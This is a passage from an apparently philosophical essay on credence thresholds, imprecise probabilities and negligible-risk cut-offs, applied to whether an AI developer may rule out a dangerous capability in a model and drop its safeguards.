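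A poor evaluator gets the opposite result. With a margin of 10 points, the argument sets the minimum at 90%. It does not recommend 90%, and the loss ratio may require far more. However, people easily slide from "we cannot tell this probability apart from zero" to "we may treat it as zero", and anyone who does so can rule out more hazards by testing less. (Whether small probabilities may ever be rounded down to zero is a separate question.)

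"Told apart from zero" is also ambiguous, because someone may know that a probability is above zero without being able to say by how much. *Imprecision and the representation of belief* (Molinari, 2022) gives the example of someone who knows that a coin is biased towards tails but not by how much. No positive number is a safe lower bound on the difference between the chances of tails and heads, but a bound of zero leaves out the person's knowledge that tails is more likely.

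**The whole-range argument.** Suppose a developer may rule out a hazard only if every credence its evidence permits is at or above the threshold. A symmetric range with half-width d runs from d below its midpoint to d above it. Its upper end cannot be higher than 1, so its midpoint cannot be higher than 1 − d, and its lower end cannot be higher than

1 − 2d.

A credence range that extends d percentage points either side of its midpoint is 2d points wide, so it cannot clear a threshold above (100 − 2d)%, wherever the midpoint lies. If the threshold is 99.9%, the whole range has to fit between 99.9% and 100%, so d can be no more than 0.05 percentage points.

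| Margin d | Lottery argument, 100 possibilities: lowest threshold | Detection argument: lowest threshold | Whole-range argument: highest threshold a range can clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 99.05% | 99.95% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 points | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99% |
| 1 point | none below 100% | 99% | 98% |
| 9 points | none below 100% | 91% | 82% |

Before testing, the developer's credence in the absence of C ranged from 80% to 98%, a half-width of nine percentage points.

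The detection and whole-range arguments conflict. Under the detection argument, the threshold must be at least 1 − d, so a cruder evaluator, whose d is larger, may apply a laxer standard. Under the whole-range argument, the same evaluator can rule out less, because a symmetric range can meet a threshold of at most 1 − 2d. No threshold satisfies both conditions when d is above zero, so a developer that accepted both arguments could never rule out a hazard on the basis of a symmetric range. It could do so only with a lopsided range that reaches 100%, such as one from 99.95% to 100% with a margin of 0.05 percentage points.

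The whole-range argument is the better one for hazards. Under it, the loss ratio sets the threshold, and d only determines whether the evidence is exact enough to reach it. A developer that knows too little also has to keep its safeguards until it learns more. Under the detection argument, ignorance counts in favour of dropping them, which is hard to defend when a missed hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a needless precaution.

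### Acceptance by the lower end of the range

Kyburg adopts the whole-range requirement almost in passing, taking "at least t" to mean that the lower bound is above t when a probability is an interval. He also ties the threshold to the stakes. If the ratio of costs to benefits in a class of decisions always lies between 1:3 and 3:1, a probability of 0.75 is no different from a probability of 1 for those decisions. A loss ratio of 3 gives the same figure, since 3/(1 + 3) is 0.75.

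The philosopher Scott Sturgeon similarly holds that a credence spread over the whole range from a suitably high threshold up to 1 works exactly like belief, according to *Character Matching and the Locke Pocket of Belief* (Wheeler, 2014). He places that range in roughly the top 5% to 15% of the scale.

Wheeler replies that much weaker and vaguer evidence can settle what to do. In one example, Claudius has drunk from one of two bottles in the dark, and a doctor must choose between rest and a stomach pump. If he drank from bottle A, rest is worth 1 and pumping is worth 0. If he drank from bottle B, rest is worth 0.1 and pumping is worth 0.9. The doctor's only evidence is Claudius's statement that A is more likely than B, which puts the probability of A between 50% and 100%. Although that range is 50 points wide, the doctor can act as if rest is best, because rest has the higher expected value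 whenever the probability of A is above 44.4%.

Wheeler's case counts against a fixed region near the top of the scale, but it fits the whole-range argument well. The doctor's break-even point leaves more than 55 percentage points above it, enough to contain the range, whereas the developer's threshold of 99.9% leaves only a tenth of a point. How much imprecision a decision-maker can tolerate depends on the stakes, and the high loss ratio of a severe hazard allows very little.

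Using the lower end also distinguishes thin evidence from good evidence when both would support the same exact credence. Molinari describes a game show in which an urn behind a curtain holds red and black balls in an unknown mix. The host draws four black balls in a row, putting each one back before the next draw. A contestant who treated the two colours evenly at the start, and revised in the standard way, would give red a probability of 1/6 on the next draw. The curtain then opens to show one red ball and five black ones. The contestant's credence is still 1/6, although they have learned a great deal.

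A developer could become 99.95% confident that C is absent after a handful of clean results or after a long and varied programme of testing. If it records only that figure, C is ruled out in both cases. If it records a range instead, the handful of results might give 97% to 99.99%, which extends below the threshold, while the long programme might give 99.92% to 99.98%, which lies entirely above it.

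Strong evidence can narrow the margin of imprecision, even though almost no one can initially assess the probability of a dangerous capability to within 0.05 percentage points. In the invented example, one colleague puts the probability of C at 20% and another at 2%, which gives odds of absence of 4 to 1 and 49 to 1. If both agree that the test results multiply the odds of absence by 250, the more worried colleague now has odds of 1,000 to 1, which just meets the threshold, and the other has odds of 12,250 to 1. Their credences in presence now range from about 0.008% to 0.1%, so the half-width of the range has fallen from 9 percentage points to less than 0.05. The colleagues did not have to settle their original disagreement, but they did have to agree on how strong the results were, which may be harder.

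Some philosophers hold that a person with no relevant evidence should have a credence spread over the whole interval from 0 to 1. Rinard objects in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that this prevents people from learning from experience in certain cases. On the committee picture, the committee for such a credence has members as close as one likes to certainty that C is present. However strong the test results are, some member was certain enough beforehand to remain almost unmoved, so the lower end of the credence in absence stays at 0 and the developer can never rule out C. The whole-range requirement is therefore workable only if the developer has some reason to exclude extreme starting credences. The most worried member of the committee in effect has a veto, so a colleague who insists on 20% must be able to point to evidence that permits that figure.

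### When the range straddles the threshold

Suppose that after testing, the developer's credence that C is absent ranges from 99.5% to 99.99%, which includes the threshold of 99.9%. Kalpak (2023), in *Imprecise Decision Theories for Lockeans*, points out that the Lockean thesis permits no attitude in such cases. It permits belief when credence is at or above the threshold, disbelief when it is at or below 1 minus the threshold, and suspended judgment in between. The developer's range lies partly in the region for belief and partly in the region for suspended judgment.

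Kalpak repairs the thesis by treating belief as a decision. A true belief gets a positive score R, a false one gets a negative score W, and suspending judgment scores zero. Someone with an exact credence who maximises their expected score believes a claim when their credence is at least −W/(R − W). If R is 1 and W is −1,000, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, the same one the developer derived from its losses. She can therefore replace the question about belief with the question of how to choose when expected scores are ranges, which decision theorists have already studied.

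She examines three rules. E-admissibility, which comes from Isaac Levi, permits an option if at least one member of the committee rates it best. Γ-maximin, from Gilboa and Schmeidler, permits the option whose lowest expected score is highest. Maximality, from Walley, permits an option unless every member prefers the same alternative to it. With the range from 99.5% to 99.99%, E-admissibility and maximality allow the developer either to believe that C is absent or to suspend judgment, while Γ-maximin allows only suspension. A developer that suspends judgment has not ruled C out, so its safeguards stay in place.

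Γ-maximin gives nearly the same answer as Kyburg's lower end when one applies it directly to the choice about safeguards. Let u be the highest probability of presence in the range and l the lowest. The worst expected loss from treating C as absent is u × L, and the worst expected loss from safeguards is 1 − l. The developer may treat C as absent when

u × L ≤ 1 − l.

With a loss ratio of 1,000 and l close to zero, u can be at most about 0.1%. The whole-range requirement sets nearly the same limit, 1/1,001, or 0.0999%. If the evidence permits every probability from 0 to 1, the formula reduces to Wald's rule of minimising the worst expected loss. Γ-maximin is less pessimistic than Wald's rule when the evidence narrows that range.

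Kalpak's 2022 talk *Decision rules for imprecise Lockeans* tests E-admissibility and Γ-maximin against conditions that a good rule might be expected to meet, and neither meets them all. Both can permit an option that is worse than an alternative according to some credence functions in the set and better according to none. This happens when the range of credences just touches the threshold, and she shows that removing such options first prevents it. A more serious failure is that the verdict on one claim can depend on which other claims are under consideration, even if no credence changes.

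An invented case with the same structure as her example shows how this happens with E-admissibility. Exactly one of two models, A and B, has C. One group of experts is 95% sure that A is free of it, another is 95% sure that B is, and the developer's threshold is 90%. The developer is permitted to rule out C in either model when considering that model alone, because one group's confidence exceeds the threshold. It is not permitted to rule out C in both, because every expert knows that one of them has it. Kalpak thinks that a rule should behave this way when people disagree about which of two claims is true but agree that the claims are unlikely to be true together. E-admissibility would also let a developer release both models by assessing them in separate meetings.

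Γ-maximin has the opposite problem, in that considering fewer claims can change its verdict. Suppose the developer has 2,000 models, exactly one has C, and there is no evidence about which. For any single model, the probability of C could be anything from 0 to 1, so the developer adds safeguards. If it decides about each model separately, it loses 1,999 units on needless safeguards. If it considers all 2,000 together, Γ-maximin favours going without safeguards, because that would lose exactly 1,000 units. Elga's complaint about the two refused bets was similar. A developer that uses the lower end of the range should therefore decide about closely linked hazards together. Where hazards are unconnected, or where the evidence gives a usable range for each, deciding about them together or separately makes little difference.

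Molinari uses maximality and obtains a result close to the Lockean thesis. One must believe a claim if the whole range of credences in it lies above the threshold, must not believe it if the whole range lies below, and may do either if the threshold falls within the range. He hesitates to call this a version of the thesis because beliefs that each meet these conditions can still be incoherent together. For example, when someone knows nothing about any claim, all their ranges run from 0 to 1, so every combination of beliefs meets the conditions, even one that includes both a claim and its negation.

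Permitting either option may be acceptable for a private belief, but it is a poor rule for releases, because the developer earns money by releasing and much of the harm would fall on others. A developer allowed to choose is likely to find reasons for the profitable option. Requiring the lower end of the credence range to clear the threshold removes that choice.

### A vague threshold, or certainty

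Once d reaches 1/n, the lottery argument leaves certainty as the only possible threshold, and some philosophers defend that conclusion for belief in general. Clarke and Dodd identify believing a claim with having a credence of 1 in it. Keefe rejects this view but describes its attractions. Any lower threshold seems arbitrary, since no one can explain why it should be 0.75 rather than 0.749. Requiring certainty also removes the lottery paradox, because nobody is certain that a particular ticket will lose.

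The obvious problem is that people would have almost no beliefs, and a developer would never rule out anything. Clarke avoids this by making credences depend on context. A credence of 1 then means certainty relative to the possibilities a person is taking seriously at the time. Someone can be certain over lunch that Strasbourg is in France and then decline to bet everything they own on it, because the offer makes them take remote possibilities seriously.

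Keefe answers that a person who would never regard such a bet as fair was not certain in the first place. She also doubts that confidence depends on how many possibilities someone ignores. An optimist and a pessimist can have the same possibilities in mind and differ only in how much weight they give them. Working through specific ways a claim might be false can even make someone more confident in it, if they find a good answer to each. Testers do something similar when they go through possible routes to an attack one by one. A developer that became certain by not thinking about those routes would not have ruled out the capability in any useful sense. A release is also a large bet, so on Clarke's account the decision to release should make the developer consider the neglected possibilities again.

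Keefe proposes instead that the threshold for belief is vague, like the boundary of "tall", and that it can rise when more is at stake. Some cases are borderline, neither clear belief nor clear lack of belief. She treats such cases as unavoidable in ordinary language. In her view, a vague threshold doesn't mean there are no beliefs, just as the vagueness of "tall" doesn't mean there are no tall people.

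A developer has to make a release decision even in borderline cases, but it can allow for a vague threshold in much the same way as for an imprecise credence. Suppose its directors would accept any loss ratio from 500 to 2,000 as reasonable. The threshold then lies somewhere between 99.80% and 99.95%. C is ruled out at every ratio in that range if the lower end of the credence in absence is at least 99.95%, and at none if the upper end is below 99.80%. Between these cases, the safeguards stay, because the asymmetry of losses that favours using the lower end of the credence also favours using the upper end of the threshold. For C to be ruled out, the whole credence range must therefore fit within the 0.05 percentage points between 99.95% and certainty, which limits a symmetric range to a half-width of 0.025 points.

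## When a small remaining probability may be ignored

A developer that drops its safeguards because C has a remaining probability of 0.05% has used its loss ratio to weigh that probability against the cost of the safeguards, rather than ignoring it. Since this method can never rule out a harm of unlimited size, some philosophers hold that a probability can be small enough to leave out of the calculation, whatever is at stake. They need a cut-off, a probability below which a possibility no longer counts.

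The usual example is Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for a wallet containing $1 and promises to bring back $1 billion tomorrow. Someone who maximises expected gain and thinks the promise has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being true should hand over the wallet. Most people think that would be foolish, and they can ignore the promise if they disregard all probabilities below a high enough cut-off.

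US regulators also use cut-offs, and *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) collects examples. The Environmental Protection Agency does not require the clean-up of an inactive waste site that adds less than one in a million to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration does not regulate a carcinogen if the risk over a working life is well below one in a thousand. These cut-offs apply to rates of harm, but Adler also includes a practice that concerns credences. Analysts who estimate a chemical's danger can't consider every possible relation between dose and illness, so they leave out those they find very improbable. Treating C as absent is more like this practice than like a limit on cancer rates.

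### Tolerance

Nicholas Smith, in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), starts from the idea that every rule for a practical activity allows some error. He thinks decision theory must too, because it guides a practical activity. He proposes that for any gamble in any decision, there is a probability threshold above zero, and a fully rational person may ignore outcomes less probable than that. Someone who does consider those outcomes makes no mistake. The principle does not specify the threshold, which may differ from one decision to the next.

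*An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, an essay from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, illustrates the idea with a building plan. The plan calls for a board 10.5 cm wide, give or take 2 mm, and a 10.6 cm board works as well as one of exactly 10.5 cm. But the 2 mm tolerance has a reason, perhaps that the same fittings hold any board between 10.3 and 10.7 cm. The essay suggests that without a similar reason for ignoring small probabilities, Smith's principle may assume what it is meant to prove.

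A developer could use its loss ratio to justify a cut-off, though Smith's argument doesn't include this calculation. Suppose the developer does not care about errors in expected loss smaller than a hundredth of a unit. With a loss ratio of 1,000, it can ignore any probability of C below 1 in 100,000, but with a ratio of a million, it can ignore only those below 1 in 100 million. This cut-off shrinks as the harm grows and falls to zero if the harm has no limit. It therefore saves some arithmetic in ordinary cases but doesn't help with the cases for which people wanted a cut-off.

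### Evidence too coarse to fix the number

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) goes further than Smith and says that people should discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever is at stake. One of his reasons is that a person lives only once. Someone who keeps taking long shots with a high expected value will probably end up badly off, and has no other lives in which the rare win could make up for it.

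Monton's other reason is that very small probabilities are "amorphous". Suppose someone who refuses the mugger might later meet a second mugger who offers $2 billion. Whether to refuse the first mugger then depends on whether the probability of meeting the second is above or below about 1 in 2 billion. Nobody can judge that, and there are countless other remote possibilities with equally large payoffs. Since people can't take them all into account, he thinks they should set all of these probabilities to zero.

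Rethink Priorities develops this into an argument about evidence. Two objects closer together than a microscope's resolution look like one. Evidence also has a resolution, or margin of imprecision. A weather forecaster may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%.

The essay uses the philosopher James Joyce's distinction between three features of evidence. Balance is how strongly the evidence favours a claim over its alternatives, and it normally shows in the credence itself. Weight is how much evidence there is, which shows in how little the credence would move if more came in. Specificity is how sharply the evidence discriminates between the claim and its alternatives, which shows in how narrow the range of permitted credences is. Someone who measures a board a hundred times with rulers marked only in whole centimetres has evidence of great weight but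 little specificity. They can be almost certain that the board is between 10 and 11 cm wide without knowing whether it is nearer 10.4 or 10.6.

Capability tests can have the same fault. If a model did poorly on ten thousand multiple-choice questions about industrial control systems, that would be weighty evidence that it couldn't guide a real attack. But the result might not distinguish a 0.01% chance that it could from a 0.1% chance, because the probability depends heavily on how well the questions represent what an attack requires. Ten thousand more questions of the same kind would add weight but hardly any specificity.

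Rethink Priorities concludes that if the evidence fixes a probability only to within some margin, nobody has to base decisions on finer differences. A probability of 0.50001 can be treated as 0.5, and for the same reason 0.00001 can sometimes be treated as zero. The essay explains this treatment using Moss and Lennertz's idea that a person may accept one credence from a range for a particular occasion. If the range includes zero, they may accept zero.

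This permission doesn't help a developer whose tests leave C with a probability between 0.02% and 0.08%, because zero is outside that range. It may also be too broad, a problem acknowledged in a note to the essay. If people think the world might be deterministic, they give some credence to a theory on which most events that don't happen had no chance of happening. Their range then includes zero for almost everything, so they would almost always be allowed to round down.

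### Risks that would need explaining

Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, keeps the cut-off for negligible risks but bases it on how abnormal a risk is rather than how probable. Smith calls a possibility abnormal if, given the evidence a person has, it would need much more explanation than its opposite.

He gives the example of someone who is about to book a trip and wonders whether they have early Lyme disease, which ticks spread. They have no symptoms and don't know of any tick bite. Having the disease would therefore take some explaining, so they may ignore the possibility. If they found a bite, having the disease would take less explaining. If they developed a rash, not having the disease would take more. Either discovery would reduce the difference in how much explanation the two possibilities need, and they might then have to take the disease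 into account.

The theory assigns each claim a degree of abnormality, from 0 for the most normal claims up through 1, 2 and so on. The degree of "X or Y" is the lower of the degrees of X and Y, because explaining either one is enough to explain "X or Y". In a lottery where some ticket has to win, the claim that one ticket or another wins has degree 0. At least one ticket's win must therefore have degree 0, and if all the tickets are alike, every ticket's win does. Under this theory, then, nobody may treat a particular ticket's win as negligible, however many tickets there are.

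Unlike a lottery win, a fatal crash on a short drive to the shops would need an explanation, such as failed brakes or a driver who lost consciousness. The crash can therefore count as negligible even if it is more probable than a given ticket winning. Smith's theory permits people to ignore such a risk but doesn't require them to. They may choose by ordinary expected value, which counts every possibility, or by expected value with the abnormal possibilities left out.

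### A billion missiles

Rethink Priorities discusses the philosopher Richard Chappell's objection to ignoring small probabilities. In a version by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, an asteroid is about to end all life on Earth. A billion people could each make a moderate sacrifice to launch a missile, and each missile has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of knocking the asteroid off course. If everyone ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million, nobody launches. Yet if everyone launched, the chance that at least one missile would deflect the asteroid is about 63%.

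Kosonen suggests that when many people face the same choice, they should evaluate their choices together and ignore an outcome only if its total probability is below the cut-off. The mugger's promise stays negligible under this rule because the stranger can either pay everyone who hands over a wallet or pay nobody, so their small chances don't add up. A developer that wants to ignore a small probability of C would need to know whether the chances add up across its models. They do over many releases if each new model has its own small chance of having C, but if the only doubt is whether models of this generation could ever guide such an attack, releasing more of them adds little to the total probability.

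A cut-off also makes people indifferent between options when one is plainly better. Suppose two missiles have the same tiny chance of hitting their target and saving the world, but the owner of one would receive $1 billion if it succeeded. Someone who treats that chance as zero has no reason to prefer that missile. Martin Smith proposes breaking such ties by ordinary expected value, with the negligible possibilities included. He offers this as a repair for his own theory, but it would also work for others.

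This repair helps a developer only when a precaution is free. If logging suspicious requests costs nothing, releasing with the log ties with releasing without it, and the tie-break favours the log. If the log costs one dollar, there is no tie, and a developer that ignores C should release without it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that leaving out a possibility also distorts the value of every act to which it is relevant, so someone who has set a state's probability to zero will refuse any bet on it. By the same reasoning, a developer that had set C's probability to zero would refuse to buy insurance against an attack at any price.

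In a harder case from Rethink Priorities, two missile launchers are free, and one has a 1 in a billion chance of success while the other has a 1 in 2 billion chance. To choose the better one, a person has to use the probabilities they were supposed to ignore. If they may use them to choose a launcher, it is unclear why they may not use them to decide whether to launch at all.

### Dividing the outcomes

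Whether an outcome falls below the cut-off depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game in which a player receives K dollars, where K is a whole number drawn at random from −1 up to a very large number. The player loses money in only one case, so the game is clearly worth playing. But if the range is large enough, every outcome is below the cut-off, and someone who ignores all such outcomes has nothing left to evaluate. Pruss presents the game as a reason to amend the practice of ignoring small probabilities rather than to give it up.

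Rethink Priorities gives a similar example of a driver deciding whether to wear a seat belt. The chance of an accident on the trip is 1 in 100,000, which is the sum of the chances of an accident in the first inch, the second inch and so on. A driver who considers each inch separately could dismiss every one of those chances.

A developer could make this mistake without noticing. Suppose that its cut-off is 1 in 10,000 and that the probability of C is 1 in 1,000. Its testers divide C into twenty mutually exclusive ways in which the model might be able to guide an attack, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. Each is below the cut-off, so testers who assess them one at a time could dismiss them all and conclude that C can be ignored. The error is easy to make because testers have good reasons to assess each way separately.

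*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) proposes a version without this fault, called tail discounting. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best. An outcome counts as extreme if the probability of getting that outcome or a worse one is at or below the cut-off, or if the probability of getting that outcome or a better one is. Extreme outcomes are used only to break ties. Because the method adds up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as bad, splitting an outcome into less probable pieces doesn't cause it to be ignored. The drawback for hazards is that the bad outcomes it sets aside are always the worst ones, which are the main reason for testing models for dangerous capabilities.

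### Where to put the cut-off

Nobody has a good explanation of why a cut-off should be one in a billion rather than one in ten billion. Monton infers his own cut-off from how much he would pay to play the St Petersburg game. In this game, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected prize, so the total is infinite. Monton would pay $50 to play, so he counts the first fifty flips and ignores the rest. His cut-off is therefore between 1 in 2⁵⁰ (about one quadrillion) and 1 in 2⁵¹ (about two quadrillion).

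Monton's cut-off of about one in a quadrillion deals with the St Petersburg game but is no use to someone testing AI models. No realistic programme of tests could bring a developer's credence that C is present down that far, so the developer would never be allowed to ignore the remaining probability. The one-in-a-million figure that US agencies use for cancer is more than a billion times higher than Monton's. A developer that used his arguments to defend a cut-off of one in a thousand would be applying them to probabilities far higher than he had in mind.

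Resolution seems to offer a principled cut-off, the point at which the evidence no longer distinguishes a probability from zero. Rethink Priorities thinks this also removes the worry that the rules of rational choice change at an arbitrary point, because the rules stay the same but people can no longer follow them below a certain probability. It concedes that some arbitrariness remains. Someone may be 75% confident that a probability is high enough to matter, and there is no agreed level of confidence at which they may stop worrying about it. A cut-off set by resolution also rises when the evidence gets worse, which was the problem with the detection argument for a threshold of 1 − d.

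Adler doubts that anyone can find the right figure. He argues that, under a range of moral theories, fully rational people willing to follow moral rules would have little use for cut-offs. For real officials, a cut-off might be a sensible way to save effort, but nobody has worked out which cut-offs save enough effort to justify the loss of accuracy. He also considers whether clear numerical rules are easier to enforce than vague ones, and answers that outsiders can dispute the risk assessment on which the number depends. Saving effort is a particularly weak reason for using a cut-off in the case of C, because the developer has already estimated the probability and multiplying it by the loss ratio takes little time.

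### Recklessness and timidity

Rejecting every cut-off also has a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers a hundred years, with the probability reduced by another 0.1% of its value, and so on. Each trade looks like an improvement because it multiplies the prize by ten for a tiny increase in risk. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so the person will almost certainly die soon afterwards.

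"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" (Beckstead and Thomas) proves that every theory about the value of gambles must accept one of three unwelcome results. A theory is reckless if it ranks a certain prize, however good, below any chance, however small, of a large enough prize. It is timid if, past some point, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability. A theory that is neither must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Ranking gambles by expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

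The same dilemma arises for harms, though the name "reckless" is misleading here because it describes the person who takes extreme precautions. This person would accept a long period of certain suffering to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of a sufficiently longer one. The timid person holds that at some point a slightly lower probability makes up for an increase in harm of any size. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments count especially heavily against timidity about harms, since it tends to require gambling with enormous suffering.

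Cut-offs produce a severe form of timidity. Suppose a developer ignores any harm whose probability is below one in a million. It would consider a 1 in 900,000 chance of a brief local power cut but ignore a 1 in 1,100,000 chance of a billion deaths. Tail discounting leads to the same choice except in a tie. It also doesn't exclude all long shots, because a gamble just above the cut-off can still outweigh a certainty if the prize is large enough, and such a gamble is hardly more attractive than one just below.

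The dilemma has less force when the harm is limited. If the harm consists of deaths among people now alive, ten tenfold increases from a single death exceed the Earth's population, and the probability has fallen only to about 99%. The argument reaches minuscule probabilities only if the harm can keep growing, for example because it includes the loss of everyone who might live in the future. For C, the developer has estimated a loss ratio of 1,000. It doesn't need to be either reckless or timid, because L/(1 + L) gives the probability at which the safeguards stop being worthwhile.

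### Why hazards are the hard case

Rethink Priorities defends rounding small probabilities down to zero in general, but describes a case that it thinks counts against doing so. A missile launcher costs c and would bring a benefit b if it worked, so it is worth buying if the probability of success is above c/b. The evidence puts that probability between zero and 1 in 900 million, and c/b is inside that range. Rounding down to zero dismisses what may be a real chance of preventing a catastrophe, which the essay calls reckless in the everyday sense. Since a person may accept any credence in the range, they have to choose one based on the practical consequences. Doing without a launcher that would have worked is much worse than wasting money on one, so the essay recommends buying the launcher.

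A hazard from an AI model has the same structure. Suppose that a needless safeguard loses 1 unit, that missing the hazard would lose 10 billion units, and that the hazard's probability is between zero and 1 in 900 million. At the top of that range, ignoring the hazard has an expected loss of about 11 units, compared with 1 for safeguards. At zero, the safeguards waste 1 unit. Rounding down to zero can therefore lose about 10 units more than using safeguards, while using safeguards can lose at most 1 unit more than rounding down. As Monton says, the evidence is too coarse to fix the probability, but that doesn't justify treating it as zero.

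Ignoring small probabilities is easier to defend when some of them favour an action and others count against it. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a missile that has a 1 in a billion chance of stopping an asteroid, but also a 1 in 5 billion chance of being stolen by terrorists who want to steer the asteroid towards the Earth. With enough possibilities like these, a calculation depends on tiny differences that nobody can estimate, and a mistake either way could be disastrous.

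A developer might claim that C is like this, because its safeguards could turn away a security engineer who would otherwise have used the model to prevent an attack. This possibility belongs in the calculation, and the developer can estimate it much as it estimates the attack itself, by asking how many such engineers there are and what else they could use. If it is comparable in size to the attack, it lowers the loss ratio. Pointing out that something good might be lost doesn't show that the two sides are equal. The essay's warning against concentrating on some improbable outcomes while ignoring others applies to those who want the release as much as to those who oppose it.

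Martin Smith disagrees with the philosophers Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson, who hold that the most extreme risks should never count as negligible. He describes a shopper choosing between two grocery shops. The route to one passes closer to some diplomatic buildings, so there is a slightly higher chance of a collision that injures an envoy, wrecks urgent negotiations and leads to nuclear war. If the shopper takes this possibility into account, it could outweigh the prices and the length of the journey. Smith is surely right that the shopper may ignore it, but the developer's case is different. The shopper has no evidence specifically about envoys and can set many equally remote stories against this one. The developer singled out C because it had some reason to expect it, and has tested for it. C was 10% probable a few months ago, so it isn't far-fetched in the way the envoy's accident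 is.

### Lottery tickets and newspaper reports

Smith's theory also raises the question of whether a high probability is ever enough to settle a matter. Someone who holds one ticket in a lottery of a million has a 99.9999% chance of losing. A newspaper reports that the council has closed a bridge, and perhaps one such report in a thousand is wrong. The ticket is more likely to lose than the report is to be true. Yet most people would treat the bridge's closure as settled and plan another route, while few would treat it as settled before the draw that their ticket will lose.

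Part of the difference comes from the stakes, since keeping the ticket is free and the prize is large. But many people with nothing to gain would still hesitate to say they know the ticket will lose. On Smith's theory, this is because a false report would mean something had gone wrong, such as a reporter's mistake or a lie, whereas the ticket could win without anything going wrong, since some ticket has to win and it could be any of them.

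Smith makes the same distinction in a case about radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials release. Suppose someone knows only that such materials release very little radon on average. If a particular batch released a lot, this would not need a special explanation, so the person is not entitled to ignore the possibility. Now suppose someone has thoroughly tested the batch for radioactivity and found it safe. If it were releasing a lot of radon after all, there would have to be an explanation of how the test missed it, so the possibility might count as negligible. Smith notes that on a purely probabilistic view, facts about averages and how levels vary could be enough by themselves to make the possibility negligible.

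A developer can reach its acceptance threshold with evidence of the weaker kind. Suppose that 1,000 earlier models all lacked C, and that the developer had no initial opinion about how common C is. If it revises its credence in the standard way, it gives the next model a 1 in 1,002 chance of having C. This is just below the 1 in 1,001 threshold set by its loss ratio, so the developer could rule out C without testing the model. That would clearly be a mistake, and Smith's question helps to explain why. If the new model did have C, nobody would need a special explanation, because new models often do things that earlier ones could not. In terms of credences, the mistake was to treat the new model as a random draw from the same population as the old ones.

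A run of clean results comes from the model itself, so it is better evidence than a record of other models. Whether it resembles the all-clear or the average depends on whether clean results would be unusual if the model had C. When better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows, nobody concluded that the earlier testers' equipment had malfunctioned. If the developer's testers used similarly limited tools, a model with C could have produced the same clean results in the normal course of testing. Under Smith's standard, the developer then may not treat the probability of C as negligible, however many times it repeats the test.

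An explanation of why the model lacks C would change this. For example, an attack might require keeping track of a network's layout over many hours, and the model might lose track within minutes whatever tools the testers provide. It could then guide an attack only if everyone had overlooked some way around this limitation. Evidence that the testers' methods bring out C in other models known to have it would also change this, since the methods would then miss C in this model only for a reason peculiar to it.

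Smith's standard, however, is too strict in some cases if it is taken as a requirement for ruling out hazards. Suppose that C counts as present if more than 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, that the attempts are independent, and that 5,000 in a row fail. A model with a success rate of 1% would have less than a one in a billion trillion chance of producing this run. Yet each failure is normal for such a model, and by the reasoning about lottery tickets, so is the whole sequence. It seems to follow that C is not negligible even here, although a developer with no other doubts would be unreasonable to keep worrying about it. The radon test has the same problem, because radioactive decay is random and a detector could in principle register nothing by chance. Smith holds that a false all-clear needs explaining, but he does not say how unlikely a run of bad luck must be before it needs an explanation.

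The standard can also be too lax, because abnormality doesn't add up as probabilities do. Smith himself describes a damaged building whose roof rests on twenty carefully tested supports and will fall if any one fails. Each failure would be abnormal, and under the rule for "X or Y" the collapse is just as abnormal as a single failure. But if each support had a 3% chance of failing independently, the roof would have a 46% chance of falling, and the building would be unsafe to occupy. In *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* (2026), Smith answers critics who make a similar point about risks adding up, but he claims only that reinterpreting the theory avoids their criticisms "to an extent".

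For hazards, then, decisions about safeguards should still rest on probability and the loss ratio. The need for explanation is most useful as a check on the probability. A developer can ask what must have gone wrong if C turns out to be present. If its only answer is that such tests often miss things, its credence that C is absent is probably too high.

An explanation also helps after release. Suppose that two developers are equally confident that their models lack C, one because a long series of tests found no sign of it and the other because its model loses track of networks within minutes. Six months later, someone publishes a tool that lets models store and retrieve notes. The developer with the explanation can see that the tool may supply what its model lacked, and knows what to test. The other developer must rerun all its tests to find out whether the earlier results still apply.

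## How far a clean test result raises the probability of absence

In the invented example, the developer starts with a 10% credence that C is present, or odds of 1:9. Given its loss ratio, it can drop the safeguards once those odds are 1:1,000 or lower. A clean result multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean result if C is present divided by its probability if C is absent.

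### One, two and three clean results

Suppose a test finds C nine times in ten when it is present and never gives a false alarm. A clean result then has a probability of 0.1 if C is present and 1 if it is absent. The likelihood ratio is 0.1, so each clean result divides the odds of presence by ten. The table gives these odds for the developer and for the two colleagues who started at 2% and 20%.

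| Independent clean results | Starting at 2% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1:49 | 1:9 | 1:4 |
| One | 1:490 | 1:90 | 1:40 |
| Two | 1:4,900 | 1:900 | 1:400 |
| Three | 1:49,000 | 1:9,000 | 1:4,000 |

After two clean results, the developer falls just short of the required odds of 1:1,000. Treating C as absent would have an expected loss of 1.11 units, compared with almost exactly 1 for keeping the safeguards. The more optimistic colleague would already drop the safeguards. After a third clean result, all three people would drop them, so a developer that requires its whole range of credences to clear the threshold needs three clean results.

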